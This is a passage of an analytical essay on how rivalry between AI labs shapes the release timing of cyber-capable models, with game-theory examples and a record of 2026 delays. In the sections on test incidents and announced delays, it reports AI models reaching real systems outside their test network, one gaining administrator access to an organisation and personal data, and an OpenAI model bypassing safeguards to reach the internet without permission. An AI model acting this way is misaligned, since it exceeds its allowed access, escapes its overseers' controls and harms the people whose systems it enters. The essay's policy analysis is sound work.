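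| Two of the three labs release three months after the first | Not applicable | 5.2 months |

Shared weaknesses lengthen the three-lab window because the labs' models tend to reach attackers at the same time, which gives attackers fewer separate chances. If the labs shared every weakness, defenders would have as much time with three labs as with one. But the example assumes that sharing weaknesses doesn't change each lab's own risk. In practice, a flaw in a cloud service that all three labs use could raise the risk for each of them and leave defenders without a secure supplier while the labs fixed it.

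An earlier open-weight release shortens defenders' window but also makes rivalry matter less. Two rivals shorten the window by 12 months if no open-weight equivalent ever arrives, by 1.7 months if one arrives at month 7, and by 0.7 months if one arrives at month 4.

The last row shows the effect of timing alone. When two labs wait three months, defenders regain 1.1 of the 1.7 months they lost to rivalry. They still lose the other 0.6 months because three labs eventually have such a model instead of one.

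### The case that rivalry shortens the window

The example treats the labs as equally careful, but the least careful lab can account for most of the risk. Suppose two labs have good security and a rate of 1/36 each, while a third has a rate of 1/6. The expected window is 3.6 months, and removing both careful labs would lengthen it only to 4.1 months. A lab that improves its own security can therefore do little for defenders if a careless rival has a comparable model.

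When more labs release these models, more people also get access to them. Vetting can keep out many criminals, but it can't ensure that every approved organisation protects its logins.

Competing labs could also make the open-weight equivalent arrive sooner, which the example doesn't account for. A developer can train a model on another model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Graphistry suggested to Axios that Z.ai might have built GLM-5.2 this way from both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. If it is right, two American labs' releases helped produce the open-weight model that attackers were soon discussing. Gated models give imitators much less output to train on, so this argument applies mainly to public releases.

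Defenders may also have planned for a longer lead. Anthropic forecast early on that other companies would need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, and a water utility might reasonably have scheduled its upgrades on that basis. But the forecast covered rival companies, not attackers, so it was the wrong deadline for a utility even before OpenAI caught up.

### The case that it makes little difference

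Axios pointed out that OpenAI also restricted its most permissive models to vetted defenders, so releasing them soon after Mythos Preview didn't by itself give attackers a new tool. The public GPT-5.5 is a harder case because only its safeguards kept people with ordinary accounts from using most of the same ability.

Open-weight models may determine how much time defenders have, whatever closed labs do. Dennison told SC Media that restricting frontier models "doesn't touch what's already sitting on a GPU somewhere," meaning on an attacker's own hardware. Many of the autumn attacks in Britain relied on cheap open-weight models, which fits this argument. The argument is weaker for advanced exploits, where open-weight models were still far behind in July. For those, leaks from closed labs could still determine when defenders run out of time.

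A second lab can also give defenders more time if the first makes them wait for access, as Anthropic did with ENISA. If the waits are roughly those ENISA faced, a defender in the example who must wait until month 5 for the only lab's model can expect 1.4 months of use before the window closes, counting zero if it has already closed. With two labs and access from month 3, the same defender can expect 2.3 months. This gain of about 0.9 months is roughly what a defender with access from the first day loses when there is a second lab.

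Defenders with access to both suppliers also have a fallback. When the US government temporarily restricted Anthropic's latest models in June, a security team that already had access to OpenAI's models could keep working. SC Media reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI advertises a system that switches to other models when one becomes unavailable. Dennison recommends using several models in any case, because they can find different flaws.

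### Is the window open but closing?

In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *The Defender's Window* that defenders had limited time to secure their systems with AI before attackers caught up. In July, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Brockman said that open-weight models were "only a few months behind the frontier" and expected one due at the end of August to make the threat much worse. OpenAI's later page, *The defender's window is closing*, defines the window as defenders' head start over attackers who use open-weight models.

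Brockman's "few months" agrees with UK AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months, and Kimi K3's results support his claim that the window was still open, at least for exploits. The window for any particular model closes as rivals catch up with it. The more worrying possibility is that each new window is shorter than the last. The fall from 6 to 10 months to 4 to 7 months suggests this, but it is based on a few models released before open-weight developers had matched the April jump.

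By December, OpenAI's best models could break into a much harder simulated network than any that Mythos Preview had faced. Defenders now have a new window to prepare for a harder kind of attack, even if the one that opened in April has closed. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

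The Record reports that Anne Keast-Butler, director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned of a narrowing window for Britain to stay ahead of its adversaries. Her warning supports Brockman's call to act, but it concerns Britain's lead over hostile states, so it doesn't confirm how far behind open-weight models are.

OpenAI's definition leaves out stolen weights, misused accounts and failed safeguards, which are the routes closed labs are responsible for. Under that definition, a rival's leak could never shorten the window. The Hugging Face incident is an awkward example for OpenAI because a lab's own agents carried out a frontier-level attack on Hugging Face without needing an open-weight model. If more labs tested such agents, a similar accident would be more likely.

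The NCSC reported a rise in attacks that began in September, just after the open-weight release Brockman was expecting. The timing is weak evidence that this release caused the attacks, because they exploited simple weaknesses and some used resold access to other models.

OpenAI benefits if alarmed companies buy its security tools, though Brockman also told readers to consider competitors' products. He sensibly advised starting with systems exposed to the internet and working through the known flaws. He had asked ChatGPT, running the public GPT-5.6 Sol, to check his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour.

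Few organisations can change their systems that easily. Fixing an open-source flaw takes an estimated three to five months from first report to installation, which would use up most of a lead of four to seven months. If open-weight developers did match Mythos Preview at their usual pace, defenders who started only when Brockman published his essay would probably have been too late to fix many of the flaws the model could find.

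## Why might rivals release sooner than any of them would choose alone?

A lab may want to hold back a cyber model for another three months while defenders install fixes, but still release it now because it expects a rival to release one. If the rival reasons the same way, both release early and neither gets the delay it wanted. A small invented game shows how this can happen.

### A release game for two labs

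Two labs have comparable cyber models. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release now or wait until defenders are better prepared. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a lab, counting revenue, reputation and any concern it has for other people's security.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
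| **Lab A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 0 by waiting. A does better by releasing in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI development in general, after more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition. The petition cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone.

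Now suppose that releasing early lowers a lab's payoff by p, through legal liability, lost trust or a regulator's penalty. A lab that releases alone gets 4 − p, and labs that release together get 2 − p each. If p is below 1, both labs still release, and the loss only makes them worse off. If p is above 2, waiting is best whatever the rival does.

If the penalty p for early release is between 1 and 2, a lab should wait if its rival waits and release if its rival releases. Suppose A thinks B will wait with probability q. Waiting gives A an average of 3q, and releasing gives it 4q + 2(1 − q) − p, so A should wait only if q is greater than 2 − p. With a penalty of 1.2, A has to be more than 80% sure that B will wait. With a penalty of 1.8, it only has to be more than 20% sure. A government that can't make the penalty large enough to prevent early release can still reduce how confident a lab must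 be in its rival's pledge to wait.

Pledges matter in this range, and so does checking them, because a lab holding back a finished model can look just like one whose model isn't ready. Under Anthropic's proposal for a pause in AI development, as Fudan University describes it, labs in several countries would stop together, subject to verification, because one lab stopping alone would achieve much less.

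It is hard to tell from executives' statements which range their labs are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answering "I think so" in January when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. A lab facing a cost below 1 might say the same, because it would also rather both labs wait than both release. The difference would appear only once its rival had waited and it could gain by releasing.

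*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, finds three similar ranges in a more detailed model. Two firms choose how fast to develop, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable. In between, either racing or restraint can persist. In one example from the middle range, the leader races because slowing down while its rival keeps racing would reduce its earnings, though only by about 1.5%.

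### Harm that everyone shares

The cost p falls only on the lab that releases early. Much of the damage may instead be shared, for example if an attack turns the public against the whole industry. Suppose each lab loses d if either releases early. If B waits, A should wait too when d is above 1. But if B releases, A loses d whatever it does. It gets 2 − d by releasing and −d by waiting, so it releases however large d is.

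Shared damage can therefore make labs willing to wait together, but it can't make waiting the best choice against a rival that has decided to release. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that a catastrophe affecting everyone cancels out of each player's decision, so they race as if it couldn't happen. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful because the leader in their model can postpone the danger by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up, but a lab with no lead can't do this.

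### How far to trust the game

The payoffs are invented, and some people think the real ones are different. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that racing is in an actor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

A value of 0 for waiting alone looks too low for cyber models. Some companies use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so the lab that releases second can still win customers. If waiting alone is worth 1, the middle range of costs disappears and any cost above 1 makes waiting best.

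The labs also face each other repeatedly. Suppose that after one early release, no lab ever waits again. A lab that releases early gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, while a lab that keeps waiting gets 3 each round. Even with no penalty for early release, waiting is at least as good if the lab gives each round at least half the weight of the one before.

People don't always respond to penalties as they're assumed to in the game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move earned more right away but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when this risk could reach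 90% than when it could reach 60%, but found no difference.

In the researchers' fullest statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80–90% higher after the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These findings are less secure because the researchers didn't predict them in advance, and the participants weren't running companies. But if labs behave similarly, a visible change in a rival's conduct may influence them more than a somewhat larger fine.

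### Racing to the precipice

The release game allows only two choices, but *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how much safety to give up for speed. The paper models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

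The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures "enmity" and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, ε/n. The two balance when

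s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The paper also solves the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Its formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
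|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk because a leader who sees a rival close behind knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between rivals. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), its safety level is only 0.2.

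Extra teams usually raise the risk too, but not when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, adding a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%.

In newer models, competition also tends to reduce safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two causes of racing, the prize for arriving first and each lab's counting only its own share of the danger. In his example, three labs race through a stage of development in 18 months that would take 69 under a common rule. The prize explains 65% of the extra risk of catastrophe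 if racing at full speed carries a 75% risk, and 44% if it carries a 25% risk. The example uses assumed figures and concerns loss of control over AI, but it suggests that making labs pay for the harm they cause would leave much of the pressure to race.

The models differ on whether more information makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know least. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The difference is that their firms can respond to what they learn, while the older model has a single race with no chance to respond afterwards. Cyber labs release AI models every few weeks, so the newer result probably fits them better. Still, news that a rival is about to launch could tempt a lab to cut its testing short.

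### Which assumptions fit cyber releases?

The trade-off between safety and speed is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays Amodei's view that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the older model, a small lead makes the best-informed leader careless.

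Several labs can succeed, so the model's assumption of a single winner fits badly. A lab that comes second loses less than the model assumes. This has much the same effect as lower enmity between labs, and should make them more cautious than the model predicts.

Other differences make the danger worse. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts all the firms equally. But if criminals use a cyber model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer much more than the lab. The model also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, whereas attackers can use whichever lab's model is easiest to misuse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls a similar problem the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor may decide the outcome for everyone.

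A lab can also release a model in stages, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, whereas a team in the theoretical model gets one chance. These options reduce the harm from many mistakes, but they don't help once attackers have stolen the weights or used the AI model to build an exploit. The table's percentages therefore aren't estimates for cyber releases. The more useful lesson is that a lab has most reason to cut corners when a rival is close behind and the lab would lose a lot by coming second.

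### "Somebody else has already released one"

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available from others. Once one lab has released a cyber model, the next can argue that its own adds little. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight model with no sign of having tested its safety, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* warned about this argument: "If dangerous models are going to exist in the world, why not release another?"

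The argument can loosen standards even if every lab applies it honestly. Suppose two labs test how many of 100 attack tasks an ordinary user can complete with a given model. Each lab will release a model only if it lets users complete at most 5 more tasks than the best public model does. At the start, users can complete 10 tasks with the best public model. One lab releases a model that raises this to 15, the other then releases one that raises it to 20, and after six releases users can complete 40.

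Neither lab has broken its rule, though both might have refused to go from 10 to 40 in one step. A fixed ceiling of 20 would have stopped them after two releases. Armstrong and colleagues call this gradual loosening a "ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others.

The argument that attackers will get the ability anyway can also be circular. If two labs plan to release comparable models in the same week, each can make this argument and be right about the other's plans, but attackers would not get the ability if neither released. When each lab's decision depends on the other's, it makes more sense to assess the combined risk added by the two releases.

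The argument that attackers already have a comparable model is strongest when that model is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw it. A gated release doesn't justify a public one, because the gate still keeps most attackers out. A public model with weak safeguards is a better reason to release, but its developer may be able to fix the safeguards, and the fix will protect fewer people if a rival has released a model with equally weak safeguards in the meantime.

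A lab can justify a release by pointing to a rival's model only if the two models are also comparable at the same task. In the summer, a lab could reasonably have pointed to GLM-5.2 when releasing a model that found flaws about equally well, but it could not have made the same argument about exploits, where GLM-5.2 was still far behind. Even a sound argument shows only that the added risk is small, since a second model may still be cheaper or easier to misuse.

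### The race to the top

Anthropic's "race to the top" theory is that competition could instead make labs more careful. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei describing it as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using "market-like forces" to spread them. Once one lab shows that a safeguard is practical, customers and regulators can demand it from the others, which can no longer say it is impossible.

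Amodei gives recruitment as an example. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

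Such pressure would change the payoffs in the release game. Suppose customers avoid a lab that releases early and reward one that waits, so that both labs get 2.5 when only one releases. Each lab then does best by waiting, whatever its rival does, even without a law or agreement.

Cyber models are a hard case for this theory because their customers often want fewer restrictions, as some of OpenAI's vetted researchers did. The people endangered by a looser model may not be customers of any lab. Regulators are more likely to act for them, and so are large banks that fear attacks on their own systems.

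Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also competes to build more capable models, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei doesn't think setting an example is enough either. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance.

The 2026 evidence is mixed on whether AI companies follow a rival's safety commitments. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Amodei committed Anthropic in September to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. But OpenAI was under pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and might have made that promise anyway. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies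 had weakened key safety commitments as their models improved. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber two months before Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so gated access isn't a clear case of OpenAI following Anthropic.

Better evidence would be a rival adopting a safeguard that costs it sales, after Anthropic adopted it and without a new law or a recent scandal of its own. Contracts that required the safeguard, or customers who left a lab because it lacked the safeguard, would show that the market caused the change. A lab's behavior when it falls behind would also be useful evidence. Loosening its safeguards to catch up would look like ordinary rivalry, but the race to the top becomes more plausible if the lab keeps them and its customers stay.

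A delay is weaker evidence because outsiders rarely know the original plan. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that when Anthropic decided to put off training its next model, only the company knew the original date. The blog also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that safety measures could cost revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. The warning is compatible with the race to the top if customers reward caution later, but it suggests that Anthropic wasn't counting on that. If labs gave an outside evaluator their planned release dates in advance, the evaluator could at least tell a deliberate delay from a model that wasn't ready.

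## Did competition speed up or delay releases in 2026?

Labs openly delayed several models and training runs in 2026, mostly because of security incidents or fears of misuse. The evidence that competition made them release sooner is weaker, consisting mainly of launch dates that fell close together and strong financial reasons to launch often. But a lab has good reason to publicise a delay and keep quiet about a rushed launch, so the public record probably makes the labs look more cautious than they were.

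### Launches that fell close together

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April, seven days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February and had GPT-5.4 by early March, so it didn't prepare the whole launch in that week. Anthropic's announcement may have moved the launch by some days or weeks, or OpenAI may have planned on that date all along.

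Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then released models on three successive days in September. Training a frontier model can take weeks or months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), and the lab must then test it, so none of the three could have started training its model in response to the others' releases. A lab with a finished model could have moved its launch by a few days, but this would matter little to defenders unless the lab skipped some testing to do so.

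Dates this close also occur fairly often by chance. Of the fifteen announcements between 7 April and 1 December, Anthropic made four and its two rivals made eleven. If the rivals had picked their dates at random from those 238 days, the chance of at least one falling within a week after a given Anthropic release would be

1 − (1 − 7/238)¹¹ ≈ 0.28

At that rate, two or more of Anthropic's four releases would have a rival close behind about 31% of the time. Rivals closely followed two of the four, in April and September. The calculation assumes that the announcements are independent. Labs that avoid the same holidays or benefit from the same technical advances would announce close together even more often, without reacting to one another.

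Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, four days after GPT-6 Cyber and ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. It may also have wanted to show investors a new product before the share sale. To tell a rushed launch from a planned one, outsiders would need to see the original schedule, a test that the lab cut short, or a safeguard that it left unfinished.

### Why a lab might hurry

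Anthropic's finances make a rushed launch plausible. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in its latest quarter. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, a six-week delay could shorten that period by nearly a quarter.

The actual loss from a delay depends on what rivals do. If they launch on schedule, the late model has less time before a better one replaces it. If every lab slips by six weeks, the loss is much smaller.

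Anthropic also must pay large costs whether or not it has a new model to sell. It has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. Its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. No company has stayed in the lead for long, and Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

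Anthropic's shareholders have less power to demand faster releases than shareholders at most companies. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a legal duty to balance investors' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. An independent trust can elect most of the directors, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements protect the founders whether they choose caution or speed.

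Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic also warned investors that caution could make it progress more slowly than less constrained rivals. The warning does not measure that effect. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, who says companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. They have a legal incentive to mention anything that could go wrong.

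Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought the company was understating how much it would give up for safety. In his reading, its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep training new models, even while it withholds a finished one from the public.

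### Delays that the labs announced

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models, tests and training at different times in 2026. Only some of these decisions directly affected what customers could use.

| Lab | What it held back | When | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of a Mythos-class model | February to June | Safeguards too weak to prevent serious misuse |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Summer | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
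| Anthropic | Some cyber tests and riskier training tasks | Summer | Its models had entered outside systems during tests |
| OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | September | A model had got round limits on internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to at least January | Better security and alignment |
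| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Misuse classifiers not good enough |

Anthropic's delay of Mythos is the best-documented case of a lab giving up a commercial lead. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing on X in October that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

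If Mythos Preview was ready in February, Anthropic was further ahead of OpenAI than the launch dates suggest. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but that would be 54 to 81 days after Mythos Preview was ready, depending on the day in February. The longer gap could still overstate Anthropic's technical lead, because OpenAI may also have finished its model some time before releasing it.

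Anthropic didn't rush to match GPT-5.5 either. After OpenAI opened that model to the public on 23 April, Anthropic waited 47 days before releasing Fable 5. If a lab concerned only with keeping up had a product it could sell at a reasonable price, it would probably have released it sooner.

That last condition leaves room for another explanation. Mythos Preview cost Glasswing members roughly three times as much per token as Fable 5.2 cost in November. A model that is expensive to run may need more work before a company can offer it to everyone, regardless of how dangerous it is. Still, many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April, which gives the early date some independent support. They could confirm that the model worked in March, but not that Anthropic could have sold it to the public then.

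### How test incidents led to pauses

Labs test a model's hacking skill on practice targets, which should be on a closed network. During the summer, several labs discovered that their models had reached real systems instead. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September.

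Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta blamed a configuration mistake during tests by Irregular, an outside testing company. Google's model entered three companies' systems in May, but Google disclosed this only about four months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. A lab that keeps an incident quiet avoids public pressure to pause.

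NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic told investors four models had reached outside systems during its tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. The testers had told a partner to disable internet access, but a mistake left it on. One model, working on a task it couldn't complete, gained administrator access to a real organisation's system and reached somebody's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified those affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

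An incident like this can delay a release because the lab has to stop testing until it has secured the test network. Without those tests, the lab can't judge how dangerous its next model is or whether the safeguards work. Training can be unsafe for the same reason. In reinforcement learning, the lab's software rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, so a badly designed task could reward it for breaking out.

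Anthropic therefore suspended some cyber tests before release and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. OpenAI had a similar problem after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's pauses probably delayed parts of the work on GPT-6 Astra by weeks. The launch may have been delayed less, because OpenAI could have used some of the time for other tests. It began giving customers access to the model on 3 September.

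The next pause also followed an incident. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

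OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Cyber 64 days later, so halting one version didn't keep customers waiting long for a newer cyber model. The delay may have let OpenAI fix some or all of the behaviour that worried its researchers.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused work during the same summer, but each had its own accident to deal with, so it is hard to credit either lab's caution to the other's example. Competition could have contributed to the accidents if hurried staff made more mistakes. The labs' accounts point to badly configured tests but don't show whether hurry caused the mistakes.

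### Anthropic's two decisions in November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued on 30 November that AI companies needed to slow down enough for safety work to keep pace. He also announced a six-week delay in pretraining and a separate pause in releases. Some press coverage confused the two. Johnson, for instance, described the pretraining delay as a delay in releasing Anthropic's latest model.

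Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

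This decision had no immediate effect on what attackers or defenders could use, because the model didn't exist yet. It could help defenders later if better security keeps attackers from stealing the weights. The delay has a cost, but it also protects Anthropic's business, since a competitor with stolen weights could copy its most valuable product.

Anthropic has paused the general release of models it has already trained, with no fixed end date. Amodei said the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." This delayed some launches. Separately, Anthropic limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and improved monitoring.

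Three weeks before the essay, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 with fewer cyber blocks and called its safeguards just as robust. That claim is compatible with the pause if the unreleased models are more capable and need better classifiers. But readers can't tell much from the word "pause" without the names of the models it covers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* pointed out that Anthropic had kept updating its top models in recent months.

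For defenders, it matters whether Anthropic holds a model back from everyone or only from the public. Amodei wrote of "general release", which would still allow vetted organisations to use the model first and get a head start. If Anthropic held the model back from them too, they would gain only extra time to prepare with older tools, and a rival could cut that time short by releasing a comparable model to the public.

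### Can outsiders check the dates?

Only Anthropic knew the original date for pretraining, and Tech Trenches adds that outsiders won't see when it starts. Anthropic alone also decides when its security work is good enough and what counts as safety work, which is exempt from its new rule of waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on improving later ones.

Anthropic's prospectus offers some support for the delay. In a version dated 26 October, the company disclosed that it had recently delayed pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. False statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic changed something in its schedule.

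The blog treats this as the delay Amodei announced in November, presented first to investors as a risk and then to the public as leadership on safety. That is plausible, because six weeks is more than a month and both accounts mention the weights. But Amodei also gave alignment as a reason, and the prospectus could describe an earlier delay. If there were two delays, they would total more than ten weeks.

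Anthropic's staff changes should be easier to verify than its schedule, at least for people inside the company. Constantin reports that dozens of technical employees had moved from core capability teams to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were moving, including several of the most senior capability leads. Anthropic also claimed to have fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These steps are stronger evidence than an announced date that Anthropic gave something up, because the people who moved can't do as much of their old work.

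Johnson reports that the evaluators METR and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. They might be able to confirm when training starts, but only if Anthropic shares its schedule and lets them publish their findings. They couldn't tell from access to a model alone when the company had originally planned to train or release it.

### What rivals did in the meantime

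Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, the last being Gemini 4 Neon. Other press coverage supports the dates for Argon and Carbon. Google claimed that Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents. This could matter for security too, because Anthropic's researchers attribute their models' cyber skills partly to general progress in coding.

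Google released all four models before Amodei's announcement. Carbon came out two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, much too soon for the filing to have prompted Google to build it. Google may have benefited from Anthropic's delay without changing its own plans.

On 30 November, Lotz reports, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But a day later OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Cyber. The company must have been preparing the model before Anthropic's announcement, so this wasn't a sudden attempt to exploit Anthropic's pause. Still, the pause had not persuaded OpenAI to stop announcing cyber models.

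Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is most of a two-month lead, but less than half of the three to five months that open-source flaws typically take to go from first report to installed fix. A lab can therefore give up much of its lead by delaying a release and still leave many defenders too little time to install fixes.

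### Safety policies that depend on competitors

The labs' safety policies can allow them to relax their own precautions when a rival is careless. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. It no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

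Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was less specific. Google said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, because some precautions benefit society much less if only one lab takes them.

These clauses concern safeguards and development, but they can also affect release dates. Suppose a lab needs two more months to finish a safeguard when a rival releases a comparable model without one. If the policy lets the first lab drop that requirement, it can release two months earlier. OpenAI's conditions offer some protection, because outsiders should at least see an announcement and can ask whether the rival's model is comparable.

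Anthropic's policy puts less obligation on it to pause when a rival is close behind, which is also when it has more to lose by pausing. Holding Mythos back from February fits the policy if Anthropic believed it had a lead of several months. By November Amodei no longer described such leads as common, so the six-week delay seems to have gone beyond what the policy required.

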